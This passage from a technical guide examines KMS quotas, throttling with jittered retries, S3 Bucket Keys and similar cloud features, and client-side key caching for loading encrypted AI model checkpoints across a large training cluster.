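Latency is the time a request takes to get an answer, regardless of the quota. It depends on the distance between the host and the KMS and, with an external key store, on the connection to the customer's key manager. Microsoft's page on HSM throughput gives no latency figures. The examples below assume 10 milliseconds per request, which an operator should replace with a measurement from the cluster's own hosts.

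An inference server that starts alone and opens all 128 files waits 1.28 seconds if it unwraps the keys one after another. If it sends 16 requests at a time, it needs eight rounds, which take 0.08 seconds. The quota doesn't limit it in either case, since 128 requests are a tiny fraction of one second's allowance on most services.

When the whole cluster starts, the quota takes over. With n files per process, latency L, p parallel requests per process, R requests in total and a quota of Q, the time is roughly the larger of two terms:

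time to unwrap ≈ max(n × L / p, R / Q)

In pattern B at 10,000 requests a second, the latency term is 1.28 seconds for a process that handles its files one at a time, and the quota term is 419 seconds. Sending requests in parallel would shorten only the latency term.

If each process sends one request at a time, the two terms are equal at Q × L processes. With a latency of 10 milliseconds, that is 100 processes at 10,000 requests a second and 18 at 1,800 a second. The example has 32,768 processes, which together could send 3.3 million requests a second even if each sent only one at a time. A loader that uses 16 parallel requests to speed up a single server makes a cluster restart worse, so it should have a setting that turns parallel requests off.

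### A time budget for loading the checkpoint

Loading requires moving the data from storage, decrypting it and unwrapping the keys. The budget below assumes, as round numbers for illustration, that storage delivers 1 TB a second to the whole cluster and that one processor core decrypts 2 GB a second with AES-GCM. In pattern B, each process reads only the 31 MB it needs from each file.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
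|---|---|---|---|
| Data read by the whole cluster | 131 TB | 131 TB | 2.1 PB |
| Transfer at 1 TB a second | 2.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Decryption on the host, one core per process | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | None, because the storage service decrypts |
| Unwrapping at 10,000 a second | 3.3 seconds | 7.0 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| Unwrapping at 100,000 a second | 0.3 seconds | 42 seconds | 44 minutes |

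Decryption takes little time in any of the patterns. In pattern A, unwrapping keys also takes little time, and the cluster spends nearly all its time moving data. In pattern B, it spends three times as long on keys as on data at 10,000 requests a second, but only a third as long at 100,000. In pattern C, keys take longer than data even at the highest default quota.

Those comparisons depend on the assumed storage speed, but there is a way to avoid assuming one. Multiplying the quota by the amount of data each unwrap makes available gives the fastest rate at which the cluster can load:

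maximum loading rate = quota × data read per key request

A rate of 10,000 key requests a second limits reads to 40 TB a second in pattern A, where each request opens 4 GB. In pattern B, each request opens 31 MB, so the limit is about 313 GB a second. In pattern C, it is 80 GB a second, or less than 20 MB a second for each host. Storage speed above the limit brings the operator no benefit.

The total time also depends on whether the steps overlap. With client-side encryption, a host that has space for the ciphertext can download it while waiting for the key, so the total is roughly the time of the slowest step. With server-side encryption, the storage service needs the key before it can send any plaintext, so the waits add up.

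The case for a cache is therefore strong when the unwrapping row is large compared with the transfer row. A longer list of files or a slower KMS does not justify one by itself. Bucket-level keys inside the storage service reduce the requests in pattern C, and caches on the hosts reduce those in patterns A and B. Outside AI, the AWS Security Blog's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* reports that NICE Actimize, which makes software for detecting financial crime, cut its KMS costs by 77% after changing how it cached keys.

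### Throttling and synchronised retries

When an account exceeds its quota, AWS KMS refuses further requests for the rest of that second and returns a ThrottlingException error. Google and Azure Key Vault return HTTP status 429, "too many requests". The refused request may be valid, so the client usually sends it again later.

Retrying immediately is the worst choice. If each attempt takes 10 milliseconds, a process that does this makes 100 requests a second, and 32,768 such processes would send the KMS more than 300 times a quota of 10,000 requests a second. Microsoft advises against immediate retries, but it says in one place that refused requests do not count towards Key Vault's limits and in another that all requests do. Operators should assume that refused requests count, in which case a cluster that retries fast enough uses up its quota on requests that cannot succeed.

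Exponential backoff doubles the wait after each refusal. For Key Vault, Microsoft recommends waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and expects the throttling to be over after that. AWS also recommends backing off, and some of its SDKs do it automatically.

Backoff alone does not solve the problem if every process follows the same schedule. The table applies Microsoft's wait times to pattern A, with all 32,768 processes starting together and a CloudHSM key store that accepts 1,800 requests a second.

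| Seconds after the start | Processes that try | Accepted | Still without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 | 1,800 | 30,968 |
| 1 | 30,968 | 1,800 | 29,168 |
| 3 | 29,168 | 1,800 | 27,368 |
| 7 | 27,368 | 1,800 | 25,568 |
| 15 | 25,568 | 1,800 | 23,768 |
| 31 | 23,768 | 1,800 | 21,968 |

After 31 seconds, two thirds of the processes have used all five retries and have no key, though the formula gives a clearing time of only 18 seconds. Because the processes all send their requests in the same six seconds, the quota goes unused in the other 26. If the loader treats the last refusal as a fatal error, one failed process restarts the whole job, and the same 32,768 requests arrive again.

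The remedy is to add a random delay, called jitter. Suppose the 23,768 processes still waiting after 15 seconds each pick a random wait between 0 and 16 seconds, instead of all waiting exactly 16. Their requests then arrive at about 1,490 a second, below the quota, and nearly all of them succeed.

Spreading out the first requests is better still. If each process waits a random time of up to 20 seconds before its first unwrap, the KMS receives about 1,640 requests a second. This rate typically varies by about 40 by chance, so it rarely reaches 1,800. The cluster has its keys after about 20 seconds, close to the minimum of 18.

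Pattern B needs longer waits and more retries because the burst lasts minutes. At 1,800 requests a second, each of the 32,768 processes can expect one successful request every 18 seconds, so random waits must average at least that long. A random wait between 0 and 36 seconds meets this requirement. The loader must also keep retrying for longer than the 39 minutes the burst takes to clear. A limit of five retries, which is sensible for an ordinary web application, would stop this job every time.

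Retries let throttled key requests eventually succeed, but a burst still takes at least as long as the number of requests divided by the per-second quota. AWS warns that a query in Athena, its service for querying files in S3, can still fail with a throttling error when it reads many small encrypted files, even though Athena backs off and retries.

Microsoft also suggests preventing the burst by spreading a deployment over a longer period, or by having one machine fetch a shared secret and pass it to the others. A training job cannot spread out its requests much, because the slowest process holds up the rest.

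### Checkpoint writes share the quota

On AWS, the GenerateDataKey requests that create keys for a new checkpoint count toward the same quota as the Decrypt requests needed to read old ones. In AWS's example, a quota of 10,000 requests per second allows 7,000 GenerateDataKey and 2,000 Decrypt requests, but not 9,500 GenerateDataKey and 1,000 Encrypt requests.

Writing usually takes fewer key requests than reading. The example checkpoint needs only 128 new keys. Even if every process saved its own file, the job would make 32,768 requests, the same as a pattern A read.

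Server-side encryption can add KMS requests when writers upload files in parts. AWS re:Post's *Why can't I upload a large file to Amazon S3* explains that S3 needs the Decrypt permission to encrypt later parts with the same key and to assemble the file, but it doesn't give the number of calls. If S3 made one KMS request for each 8 MB part, saving the 128 files would take 64,000 requests. That would take 6.4 seconds at 10,000 requests a second, or about 36 seconds at 1,800.

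A collision between jobs is the greater risk. If a second cluster in the same account starts loading in pattern B while the first is saving a checkpoint, the saving job's 128 requests compete with four million others for the next seven minutes. Each refused request can delay the save, and if training pauses until the save finishes, all the job's GPUs sit idle. Running the two jobs in separate AWS accounts removes the conflict, provided that the root key is not in a custom key store.

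Maintenance also uses the quota. Re-wrapping the data keys of 1,000 old checkpoints under a new root key takes 128,000 ReEncrypt requests. Sending them at full speed would use the entire quota of 10,000 requests a second for about 13 seconds, while limiting them to 100 a second would take about 21 minutes and leave 99% of the quota for the training jobs.

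## Bucket-level keys inside the storage service

In pattern C, where Amazon S3 decrypts the files, S3 may send the KMS a request for every range of a file that a host downloads. At 10,000 requests a second, the cluster would wait more than seven hours for keys. Amazon S3 Bucket Keys, which AWS launched in 2020, removes most of those requests. S3 gets an intermediate key from the KMS, keeps it for a limited time and uses it for many files. The training hosts need no new code and never hold the key.

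### How S3 creates and reuses a bucket-level key

AWS describes what happens when a job saves files to a bucket with the feature turned on:

1. S3 gets a bucket-level key from the KMS, which generates it under the customer's root key.
2. S3 keeps that key for a limited period and uses it to create a separate data key for each new file.
3. After that period, S3 gets a new bucket-level key for later uploads.

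Each of the 128 shard files in the running example still has its own data key, but S3 no longer needs a KMS request for each one.

A job may read a checkpoint months later, when S3 no longer has the key in memory. An expert's answer on AWS re:Post, under the question *decrypt objects that have been encrypted with a short-living bucket key*, explains how S3 recovers the key. S3 stores every bucket-level key in the bucket in wrapped form. When a caller first reads a file that depends on one, S3 sends the wrapped key to the KMS on the caller's behalf and derives the file's data key from the result. S3 then holds the plaintext bucket-level key for a limited time, during which the same caller can read any file under that key without another KMS request. The answer is not official documentation, but it is consistent with AWS's guide.

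AWS calls the key "short-lived" but does not publish its lifetime for writing or reading. It also does not say whether all of S3 shares one copy or many S3 servers each fetch their own.

An operator turns the feature on for a whole bucket with one command:

```
aws s3api put-bucket-encryption --bucket checkpoints \
  --server-side-encryption-configuration '{"Rules": [{
    "ApplyServerSideEncryptionByDefault": {
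      "SSEAlgorithm": "aws:kms",
      "KMSMasterKeyID": "<root key ARN>"},
    "BucketKeyEnabled": true}]}'
```

An Amazon Resource Name (ARN) is the full identifier of an AWS resource, such as a key, a bucket or a file. The bucket-level key setting is only a default, because an upload can override it with a request header. A badly configured writer could therefore save files without a bucket-level key. An S3 HeadObject request, which returns a file's metadata, shows whether that happened.

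Bucket Keys work with keys that the KMS created, imported keys and keys in a custom key store. They help most with a CloudHSM key store, because its quota is low and fixed. Bucket Keys do not work with DSSE-KMS, S3's option for two layers of encryption.

### Who counts as one requester

S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester so that the KMS log records that requester's access. Two callers are different requesters if they use different roles or accounts, or the same role with different scoping policies. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on temporarily, and a scoping policy is an optional further limit on those permissions for one session.

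The 4,096 hosts in the running example normally each start a separate session under one training role. S3 used to fetch a different bucket-level key for every session, which made bucket-level keys much less useful for clusters. According to AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, sessions now share a key if they come from the same role and have identical scoping policies. S3 can therefore treat all 4,096 hosts as one requester.

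An operator can lose this benefit by accident. If a job scheduler gives each host a scoping policy that lets it read only its own shard files, a stolen session exposes less of the model, but S3 would treat the cluster as up to 4,096 requesters. Giving every host in a job the same policy avoids the problem and still keeps the job out of other runs' files.

### Pattern C with a bucket-level key

With Bucket Keys on, the number of KMS requests no longer depends on how many ranges the hosts download. A rough estimate is

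KMS requests ≈ requesters × bucket-level keys × cache periods × separate caches

where "bucket-level keys" is the number that protect the checkpoint's files, "cache periods" is how many times S3 drops and refetches each key during the load, and "separate caches" is the number of places inside S3 that each keep their own copy.

The operator controls the first factor and influences the second. A job that saves all 128 files under one role within seconds or a few minutes probably uses one bucket-level key or a handful. In the worst case, each file would have its own key. The last two factors depend on how AWS runs S3. The table assumes a single cache that keeps each key for five minutes, which is an invented figure. At 1 TB a second, pattern C takes 35 minutes, or seven cache periods.

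| Requesters | Bucket-level keys | KMS requests per load | Time at 10,000 a second | Cost per load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 1 cent |
| 1 | 128 | 896 | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 1 cent |
| 4,096 | 1 | 28,672 | 2.9 seconds | 9 cents |
| 4,096 | 128 | 3.7 million | 6.1 minutes | $11 |
| Any number | Feature off | 262 million | 7.3 hours | $786 |

The unpublished numbers matter little if the hosts share a role. Even if a thousand S3 servers each fetched their own copy, the count in the first row would rise to only 7,000 requests, less than one second's quota. With 4,096 requesters and 128 keys, a thousand separate caches could eliminate the benefit, so planning for a single role is safer.

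The start of the load could still produce a burst of KMS requests. If each host opens 16 ranges at once, 65,536 downloads reach S3 before the first unwrap returns. AWS does not say whether S3 combines the resulting requests. If S3 sends them separately, processing them takes up to 6.6 seconds at 10,000 requests a second, or 36 seconds with a CloudHSM key store.

Bucket Keys also help patterns A and B if S3 does the encryption. Without them, if S3 unwraps a key for every 8 MB range, pattern A could cause 16.4 million KMS requests, compared with 32,768 when each process unwraps one key per file. Pattern B would cause about 16.8 million, because each 31 MB slice takes four ranges. At 10,000 requests a second, each pattern's requests would take nearly half an hour.

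### What "up to 99 percent" means

AWS advertises that Bucket Keys reduce KMS request costs by up to 99%. The monthly charge for keeping a root key, which AWS bills separately, stays the same.

In the running example, nine or ten restarts a day in pattern C would cost about $7,400 in KMS requests. Cutting requests by 99% would lower that to about $74 a day but still leave 2.6 million requests for each load, which take 4.4 minutes at 10,000 a second. Bucket-level keys should cut requests by more than 99% during a checkpoint load, because all the hosts read the same files at the same time.

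The saving depends on a few requesters reading many files under the same bucket-level key in a short time. AWS says the age of the files also matters. Files that a job wrote together are likely to share a key, but files from different months will not. A research team that reads one shard file from each of 1,000 old checkpoints would need about 1,000 unwraps. If it read each file in a single request, it would need the same number without a bucket-level key.

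The evidence for large savings comes from AWS and customers it chose to quote. When S3 began sharing keys across sessions, AWS saw savings in customers' analytics workloads rise from 55% to as much as 99%. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and had used Bucket Keys since 2020, reported that its KMS costs fell by up to 50% more after the change. Another customer, Pomelo, reported a 95% reduction in request costs from adopting the feature. These were data-analysis jobs, not checkpoint loads, but in both cases many machines read under one role.

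### What the operator gives up

**Permission checks.** The KMS checks the key policy only when S3 sends it a request, and AWS says that requests served by the cached bucket-level key skip this check. If an operator removes the training role from the key policy, S3 can keep decrypting files for that role until it drops the cached key, and the operator cannot look up how long that takes. The role's permission to read the bucket is checked separately, so an operator who needs to cut off a role should remove both permissions.

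**Log detail.** The KMS log entries name the bucket instead of the file, and there are fewer of them. A load that previously left an entry for each key request might leave a handful. An investigator could tell that the training role used the bucket's key, but not which shards it read or which of the 4,096 hosts read them. An operator who needs a record per file should check that CloudTrail is also logging S3 file reads, which AWS calls data events. In pattern C, that log would gain an entry for each ranged read, or 262 million per load.

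Turning on S3 Bucket Keys can break key policies based on file names. Without Bucket Keys, S3 uses the file's ARN as the encryption context, so a key policy can allow a role to open only files whose names begin with a certain run's name. With Bucket Keys, S3 uses the bucket's ARN instead. A rule that allows access only to named files then rejects every request, and the job fails. A rule that denies access to named files is more dangerous because it silently stops matching any requests. AWS tells customers to update such policies before turning the feature on.

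An operator can keep two training runs apart by putting them in separate buckets or by using a separate root key for each. Separate root keys work even within one bucket, because S3 shares a bucket-level key only among files under the same root key. An evaluation team with permission for only one run's root key cannot open the other run's files.

A leaked bucket-level key could be used to decrypt every file that depends on it, perhaps the whole checkpoint instead of one shard file. This matters less than it would on a training host, because the key stays inside S3, which already handles the plaintext of every file it decrypts.

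### Files that already exist

Files already in the bucket keep their old wrapping when an S3 Bucket Key is turned on, so S3 makes as many KMS requests for them as before. AWS's *Configuring your bucket to use an S3 Bucket Key with SSE-KMS* tells customers to copy these files with CopyObject, and a batch job can do this for a whole bucket.

A file can be copied in place, but this resets its last-modified date, which S3's automatic deletion rules rely on. If a rule deletes checkpoints after 30 days, copying one on day 29 keeps it for another 30 days. A single copy operation is enough for each of the example's 4 GB shard files, but files over 5 GB need a multipart copy.

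AWS recommends leaving old files alone if jobs read them only for a short time after writing them. That describes most training checkpoints, since a restart uses the latest one. Copying the files makes sense for a finished model that inference servers will load for months.

### Oracle's bucket keys

Oracle has added a similar feature to its Object Storage service, using a bucket-level intermediate key protected by a root key that the customer manages in Oracle's Vault service. Oracle says the intermediate key wraps the files' data keys, while S3 derives data keys from its bucket-level key, but the effect on KMS traffic is the same.

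The announcement lists AI training, inference and checkpoint processing among the workloads that should benefit, and recommends the feature for pipelines that repeatedly load models or checkpoints. It names lower read and write latency and a smaller risk of throttling as benefits, but not lower prices. It gives no measurements and does not cover how long the service keeps a key, when it rechecks permission or what the logs record. Operators should ask Oracle about these three points before relying on the feature for sensitive weights.

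Oracle leaves the feature off by default and says files without bucket-level keys have the strongest isolation. As with S3, old files keep their wrapping, but changing it takes less work. Oracle's *Re-encrypting an Object Storage Bucket's Data Encryption Keys* describes a single command that re-encrypts all the data keys in a bucket. For the example checkpoint, this means rewrapping 128 small keys instead of copying 512 GB.

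### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure Storage has a built-in intermediate key. According to Microsoft, the customer's root key wraps one encryption key for the whole storage account. Azure services cache the unwrapped key and periodically recheck their permission to use the root key, so the number of KMS calls does not grow with the number of hosts. The root key must be an RSA key. Microsoft measured only 160 unwraps a second for a 4,096-bit RSA key on one Managed HSM partition, but this hardly matters at a few calls an hour.

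Microsoft publishes more detail for Azure Monitor, a service that stores logs. Microsoft's *Azure Monitor customer-managed keys* gives these rules for its storage:

- It contacts the key vault every 6 to 60 seconds, which is 60 to 600 times an hour and more than the "few calls" that Microsoft describes for Azure services in general.
- It applies a change in key permissions within an hour.
- If it cannot reach the key vault because of a temporary fault, it keeps using the cached key.

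The last rule keeps data available during an outage but lengthens the wait before a revocation takes effect. Azure Monitor's timings may not apply to Azure Storage, where checkpoints would be stored. But they show that a provider can publish its cache limits, which AWS has not done for Bucket Keys.

Google Cloud Storage's guide to customer-managed keys describes no feature like Bucket Keys, and whether the service needs one depends on the type of root key. Google Cloud says that reads and writes under a software-protected key use no KMS quota, so pattern C would not exhaust it. Operations under an HSM key do count, but the guide does not specify whether a download in many ranges counts once or many times. If every range counted, pattern C would take six days at the default 500 operations a second, so the operator should measure this first. Google Cloud also says that Autokey, its tool for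 creating keys automatically, always creates HSM keys, so operations under those keys count against the quota.

Azure and Google also differ from S3 in whose key permissions they check. S3 sends its KMS request on behalf of the reader, so the reader needs permission to use the root key. Azure Storage uses an identity that belongs to the storage account, and Google Cloud Storage uses a service account that belongs to the project, so in both services anyone who can read the file gets the plaintext without needing key permission.

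Envelope encryption inside the storage service gives less protection against an overly broad storage permission. On Azure or Google Cloud, a contractor with read access to every bucket can open a checkpoint if the storage service still has access to the key. Disabling the key blocks the contractor, but on Azure it also blocks every other reader with a "403 Forbidden" error.

### Choosing between a service-side cache and client-side encryption

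A service-side cache is enough if the operator trusts the storage provider with plaintext weights and if the hosts read under one role. For a large cluster that reads checkpoints from S3, Bucket Keys are the simplest fix, since they need one bucket setting and a review of the key policies.

A small cluster may not need bucket-level keys. If 16 evaluation hosts each download the example checkpoint in 8 MB ranges, S3 makes at most about a million KMS requests, which cost $3 and take 10 seconds in a region with a quota of 100,000 requests a second. At this scale, an operator who wants key permissions and KMS logs for each file can leave the feature off.

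Client-side encryption still makes sense with Bucket Keys when the storage provider must not see the weights or when the files pass through other machines. Bucket Keys add another reason to use it, because an operator who encrypts on the hosts can use run and step labels that the storage service cannot replace with a bucket name. On Azure and Google Cloud, client-side encryption also restores the separate key permission that stops an account with too much storage access from reading the checkpoints.

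The outer layer of encryption that S3 adds to such files by default does not use the customer's KMS quota. Bucket Keys would not help with the inner layer, because the hosts send those key requests directly to the KMS.

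## Caching keys on the training nodes

The operator can keep keys in memory on the cluster to reduce the key requests that the training hosts make themselves. This saves requests only if a process needs the same key twice, and most processes don't during a restart.

### Reusing a key to write and reusing a key to read

An encrypting cache lets a writer use one data key for several files, which saves GenerateDataKey calls. A decrypting cache keeps a data key that the KMS has already unwrapped, which saves a Decrypt call if a reader encounters the same wrapped key again.

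An encrypting cache would help little in the running example. Saving the checkpoint takes only 128 GenerateDataKey calls, and the 128 processes that write one file each could not share a key through caches in their own memory. If a single process wrote all 128 files under one data key, the benefit would come when other processes read them. Pattern B, in which every process opens every file, would then take 32,768 requests instead of 4,194,304. Wrapping all 128 data keys together has the same effect, but both methods give up the separation between shards.

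A decrypting cache in each process does not reduce the number of requests during a cold restart. In pattern A, each process opens one file and must decrypt one wrapped key, which is not yet in its cache, so the cluster makes 32,768 requests with or without the cache. In pattern B, each process must decrypt 128 different wrapped keys, and the count stays at 4,194,304.

The cache does help a process that reads the same file more than once. If a loader opened every file once to read its index and again to read the weights, pattern B would double to 8.4 million requests, and a cache would bring it back to 4.2 million. The saving is much larger when each host copies the whole checkpoint in 8 MB ranges and its library unwraps the key for every range. A cache shared by each host's download threads would reduce the cluster's requests from 262 million to 524,288.

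Keeping the cache through a restart rarely helps either. The example cluster restarts about every two and a half hours. If it saves a checkpoint every 40 minutes, as Lockwood's 800-billion-parameter run did, the latest checkpoint after a failure has data keys that no reader has unwrapped yet. The cached keys are useful only if the job fails again before its next save and reloads the same checkpoint.

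### The AWS Encryption SDK's cache

The AWS Encryption SDK has had a data-key cache since August 2017. AWS (2017) offered it to applications that had hit the KMS request limit and could not solve the problem by raising the limit. The cache consists of a store in the process's memory, which discards the least recently used key when full, and the caching cryptographic materials manager (caching manager), which controls whether the process may reuse a stored key.

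AWS's *Data key caching details* sets out what happens when an application encrypts a file:

1. The caching manager searches the store for a data key with the same encryption context and algorithm settings.
2. If it finds one, it updates the key's age and usage counts and compares them with the operator's limits.
3. If the key is within the limits, the SDK encrypts the file with it and makes no KMS call.
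4. If the key is over a limit, the manager discards it. It then gets a new key from the KMS, as it does when it finds no match, and stores the plaintext and wrapped copies.
5. The SDK writes the wrapped key into the file's header.

The cache reuses a key only for files with the same encryption context. The labels used earlier in the running example include a shard number that differs for every file, so no two files could share a key.

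The SDK caches only keys whose algorithm settings include a key derivation function, which computes a separate encryption key for each file from the data key. Without that step, the first frame of every file would use the same initialization vector with the same key.

For decryption, the store holds the plaintext data key and, if the writer signed the file, the key that verifies the signature.

AWS's *Setting cache security thresholds* defines the three limits that the caching manager enforces. A message is one encryption operation, which here means encrypting one shard file.

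| Limit on a cached key | Required? | Allowed values | Default | Applies to decryption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum age | Yes | Anything above 0 | None | Yes |
| Messages encrypted | No | 1 to 2³² | 2³² | No |
| Bytes encrypted | No | 0 to 2⁶³ − 1 | 2⁶³ − 1 | No |

The two optional limits have no practical effect until the operator lowers them. At the defaults, one data key could encrypt about 18 million copies of the example checkpoint. The byte limit counts the file the SDK is about to encrypt, so with a limit of 10 GB, a data key would encrypt two 4 GB shard files and the third would get a new key. A key's first use is exempt from every limit, so even a limit of 1 GB would let each key encrypt one whole file.

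Maximum age is the only one of the three limits that restricts a reader. AWS's *Data key caching example code* sets a maximum age of five minutes and a limit of 100 messages for the writer, but only a maximum age of ten minutes for the reader.

The operator also limits how many keys the store can hold. The sample code sets the limit to 100, and AWS suggests testing with 5 to 10. Both are too low for a loader that goes through the 128 files twice in the same order. With a limit of 100, the store discards each key shortly before the loader needs it again, so every lookup fails. Raising the limit to 128 fixes this.

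A loader can also miss every time if it creates a new caching manager for each file. Several managers can use one store, but AWS's *Caching APIs*, the reference for the C version, explains that they do not use each other's keys unless the program gives them the same partition ID. By default, each manager generates a random ID, so a new manager cannot find the keys that earlier ones stored.

If the SDK does not know how long a stream will be when encrypting it, it cannot enforce the byte limit, so it skips the cache and gets a new key. The program can avoid this by giving the size in the encryption request. In Java, according to AWS's *CachingCryptoMaterialsManager*, the program sets a maximum input length on the stream before writing any data. Checkpoint code can usually do this because it knows the size of every block of weights in advance, unless it compresses the weights as it writes them.

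### Versions, and when to use the cache

Support for data-key caching depends on the programming language, and AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which languages have it. The page with the sample code lists caching as available in every language that the SDK supports, but AWS excludes .NET elsewhere in the same guide. The C, Java, Python and JavaScript versions have it. Version 3 of the Java SDK deprecates the caching manager, and AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) adds that the manager works there only with the older interface for wrapping keys. The hierarchical keyring, a newer AWS design with its own cache, is therefore the better choice for a new Java project.

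By default, the SDK generates a new data key for every encryption. AWS advises caching data keys only when an application cannot otherwise meet its performance goals, and then only as much as it needs. In its 2017 post, AWS tells customers to request a higher KMS quota first, because they don't need a cache if that solves the problem.

A higher quota shortens the wait in pattern B without changing the loader or leaving keys in memory. The quota for a CloudHSM key store is fixed, so operators who use one don't have this option.

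### Cache stampedes

An ordinary cache can allow a cache stampede, in which many threads need the same key at once and each requests it separately. For example, if a key expires while 16 threads are using it, all 16 look it up, find nothing valid and call the KMS, although one call would have been enough.

According to the AWS Security Blog, this problem got worse over time at NICE Actimize, a financial-crime software company. The company encrypts millions of messages a day for hundreds of customers, with a separate root key for each customer, and it used the SDK's caching manager. When a customer's data key expired, many threads called GenerateDataKey at once, and each received a different new key. Records written under those keys carried different wrapped keys, so readers found fewer matches in their caches and called Decrypt more often. Eventually the company's database tables had 30 distinct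 data keys for every 100 records.

NICE Actimize fixed this with single-flight loading. When several threads request a key that isn't cached, one calls the KMS and the others wait for the result. The company put two caches that work this way around its KMS client, one for GenerateDataKey and one for Decrypt. By default, they refresh a key after an hour, and one thread refreshes it while the others keep using the old copy.

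AWS and its customer reported that the KMS bill fell by 77%, but that drop also reflects a new rotation policy, so the share due to single-flight loading is unknown. The workload was small messages, not checkpoints. A checkpoint writer needs only 128 data keys, so it cannot produce the mass of extra keys that caused most of the trouble in that case.

The read side is closer to a checkpoint load. Suppose the eight processes on a host share one key cache, and in pattern B they all request shard 1's key at the same moment. Without single-flight loading, the cache could send eight requests for each key, and the cluster would make as many as 4,194,304 calls, the same as with no sharing. With single-flight loading, the cache sends one request for each key, and the cluster makes 524,288 calls.

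A single-flight lookup is short enough to write by hand:

```
get_key(wrapped, labels):
    id = hash(wrapped, labels)
    with lock:
        if id in cache and now < cache[id].expiry:
            return cache[id].key
        first = id not in pending
        if first:
            pending[id] = new Future()
        future = pending[id]
    if first:
        try:
            key = KMS.Decrypt(wrapped, labels, root_key_id)
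            with lock: cache[id] = {key, expiry: now + ttl}
            future.succeed(key)
        except error:
            future.fail(error)
        with lock: delete pending[id]
    return future.wait()
```

The lock protects only the cache and the list of pending requests. The program releases it before calling the KMS, so a slow request for one key does not delay requests for others. The identifier includes the labels because the KMS checks them only when it receives a request. A cache that matched on the wrapped key alone would return the unwrapped key to a caller with the wrong labels.

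### The hierarchical keyring

A keyring is the Encryption SDK component that wraps and unwraps data keys. The hierarchical keyring reduces requests by adding an intermediate key, which AWS calls a branch key. This key plays the same role on the hosts as a bucket-level key does in S3.

The operator first creates a branch key under a root key in the KMS and stores the wrapped key in a table in DynamoDB, AWS's database service. AWS calls this table the key store. The KMS generates the branch key through GenerateDataKeyWithoutPlaintext, so the operator's machine receives only the wrapped copy.

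To write a shard file, the keyring generates a data key on the host. It then needs the branch key. If the local cache does not have it, the keyring reads the wrapped copy from the table and has the KMS unwrap it. Everything after that happens on the host. According to AWS, the keyring computes

wrapping key = KDF(branch key, salt, "aws-kms-hierarchy")

wrapped data key = AES-GCM(wrapping key, IV, AAD, data key)

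where KDF is a key derivation function based on HMAC-SHA-256, the salt is 16 random bytes and the IV is 12 random bytes. AAD contains the branch key's name and version and the file's encryption context. Each data key therefore gets its own wrapping key, although all of them come from one branch key.

A reader finds the salt and the branch key's version in the file's header, recomputes the wrapping key and unwraps the data key without calling the KMS. Old versions of a branch key stay in the table after a rotation, so readers can still decrypt old checkpoints.

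AWS gives the example of 10,000 encryptions within a cache limit of 15 minutes. An ordinary keyring makes 10,000 KMS calls, and the hierarchical keyring makes one. The saving for a checkpoint depends on the read pattern, because every process has its own cache and starts with it empty:

- In pattern B, each process makes one call for the branch key instead of 128 for data keys, so the cluster makes 32,768 calls instead of 4.2 million. At 10,000 requests a second, the wait falls from seven minutes to 3.3 seconds.
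- In pattern A, each process exchanges one call for a data key for one call for a branch key, and the cluster still makes 32,768.

According to the AWS Security Blog post, later hosts take the branch key from the table without calling the KMS, which would mean fewer KMS calls than counted here. According to the SDK's documentation, however, the table holds only wrapped copies, and each cache that lacks the branch key makes its own KMS call. The counts here follow the documentation.

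A branch key also remains useful across restarts. It protects every checkpoint written while it was active, so an unexpired cached copy lets the host decrypt a checkpoint it has never read, which an ordinary data-key cache cannot do.

The keyring's default cache also handles stampedes. Ten seconds before a branch key expires, one thread refreshes it while the others continue using their existing copy. AWS's alternative MultiThreaded cache lacks this feature, so all its threads may call the KMS when the key expires. The operator has to choose that cache explicitly and has little reason to do so.

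The loader should create one keyring and reuse it for every file. By default, each new keyring starts with an empty cache, so a loader that creates one per file would again make one KMS call per file.

The keyring is available for Java, .NET, Python, Rust and Go. Training jobs usually run on Python, but the Python version does not support multithreading. AWS says that no thread-safe Python keyring supports a cache, and that threads must not share a keyring that calls the KMS. A Python loader can do all the unwrapping in one thread, or a separate Rust or Go program can do it for the whole host.

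The keyring adds a dependency on the table. If DynamoDB is unavailable, a host without a cached branch key cannot open a checkpoint. If the operator loses the table and has no backup, nobody can open any checkpoint that depends on it, even with the root key intact. On a cold start, all 32,768 processes read the same table entry at once, so the operator should check the request limits of both the database and the KMS. Files written with the hierarchical keyring can only be opened with it, which makes it hard to switch to another method later. NICE Actimize chose its own cache partly because it did not want to provision, monitor and back up a database that every encryption depended on. AWS still considers the keyring the best choice for most organizations.

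The KMS receives the branch key's name and version instead of the shard file's labels, so a key policy can no longer set different rules for different shards or steps. An operator can attach labels to a branch key when creating it, and the SDK passes these to the KMS with the prefix `aws-crypto-ec:`. Using one branch key per training run, labelled with the run's name, would preserve the rule that lets an evaluation team open only run `r17`.

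### Four designs for a cluster

A per-process cache doesn't share keys with other processes, so the KMS unwraps each of the 128 data keys 256 times in pattern A and 32,768 times in pattern B. The table compares four ways for processes to share keys and avoid these duplicates, with a variant that adds branch keys. The calculated counts assume a cold restart and single-flight loading.

| Design | KMS calls, pattern A | KMS calls, pattern B | What the cluster newly depends on | What the KMS log records |
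|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache in each process | 32,768 | 4,194,304 | Nothing | Each key request, with the file's labels and the host |
| Key agent on each host | 32,768 | 524,288 | A program running on every host | One request per host and file |
| Key agent with branch keys | 4,096 | 4,096 | The same program and a database table | One request per host, with no file labels |
| Leader sends out keys | 128 | 128 | The leader and an encrypted channel to every host | 128 requests, all from the leader |
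| Leader decrypts and sends out weights | 128 | 128 | The leader and a fast network between hosts | 128 requests, all from the leader |

**A cache in each process** is the simplest to run, and a process can fail without affecting the others. It also leaves the best record of which host obtained the key to which shard. The record usually doesn't show which of the host's eight processes obtained the key, because they normally share credentials.

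A **key agent** is a small program that holds the keys for one host. The eight training processes request keys from it over a local connection, and it calls the KMS for any it doesn't have. It should keep the keys only in memory, since AWS warns against writing plaintext data keys to disk, and it should check which local user is making each request.

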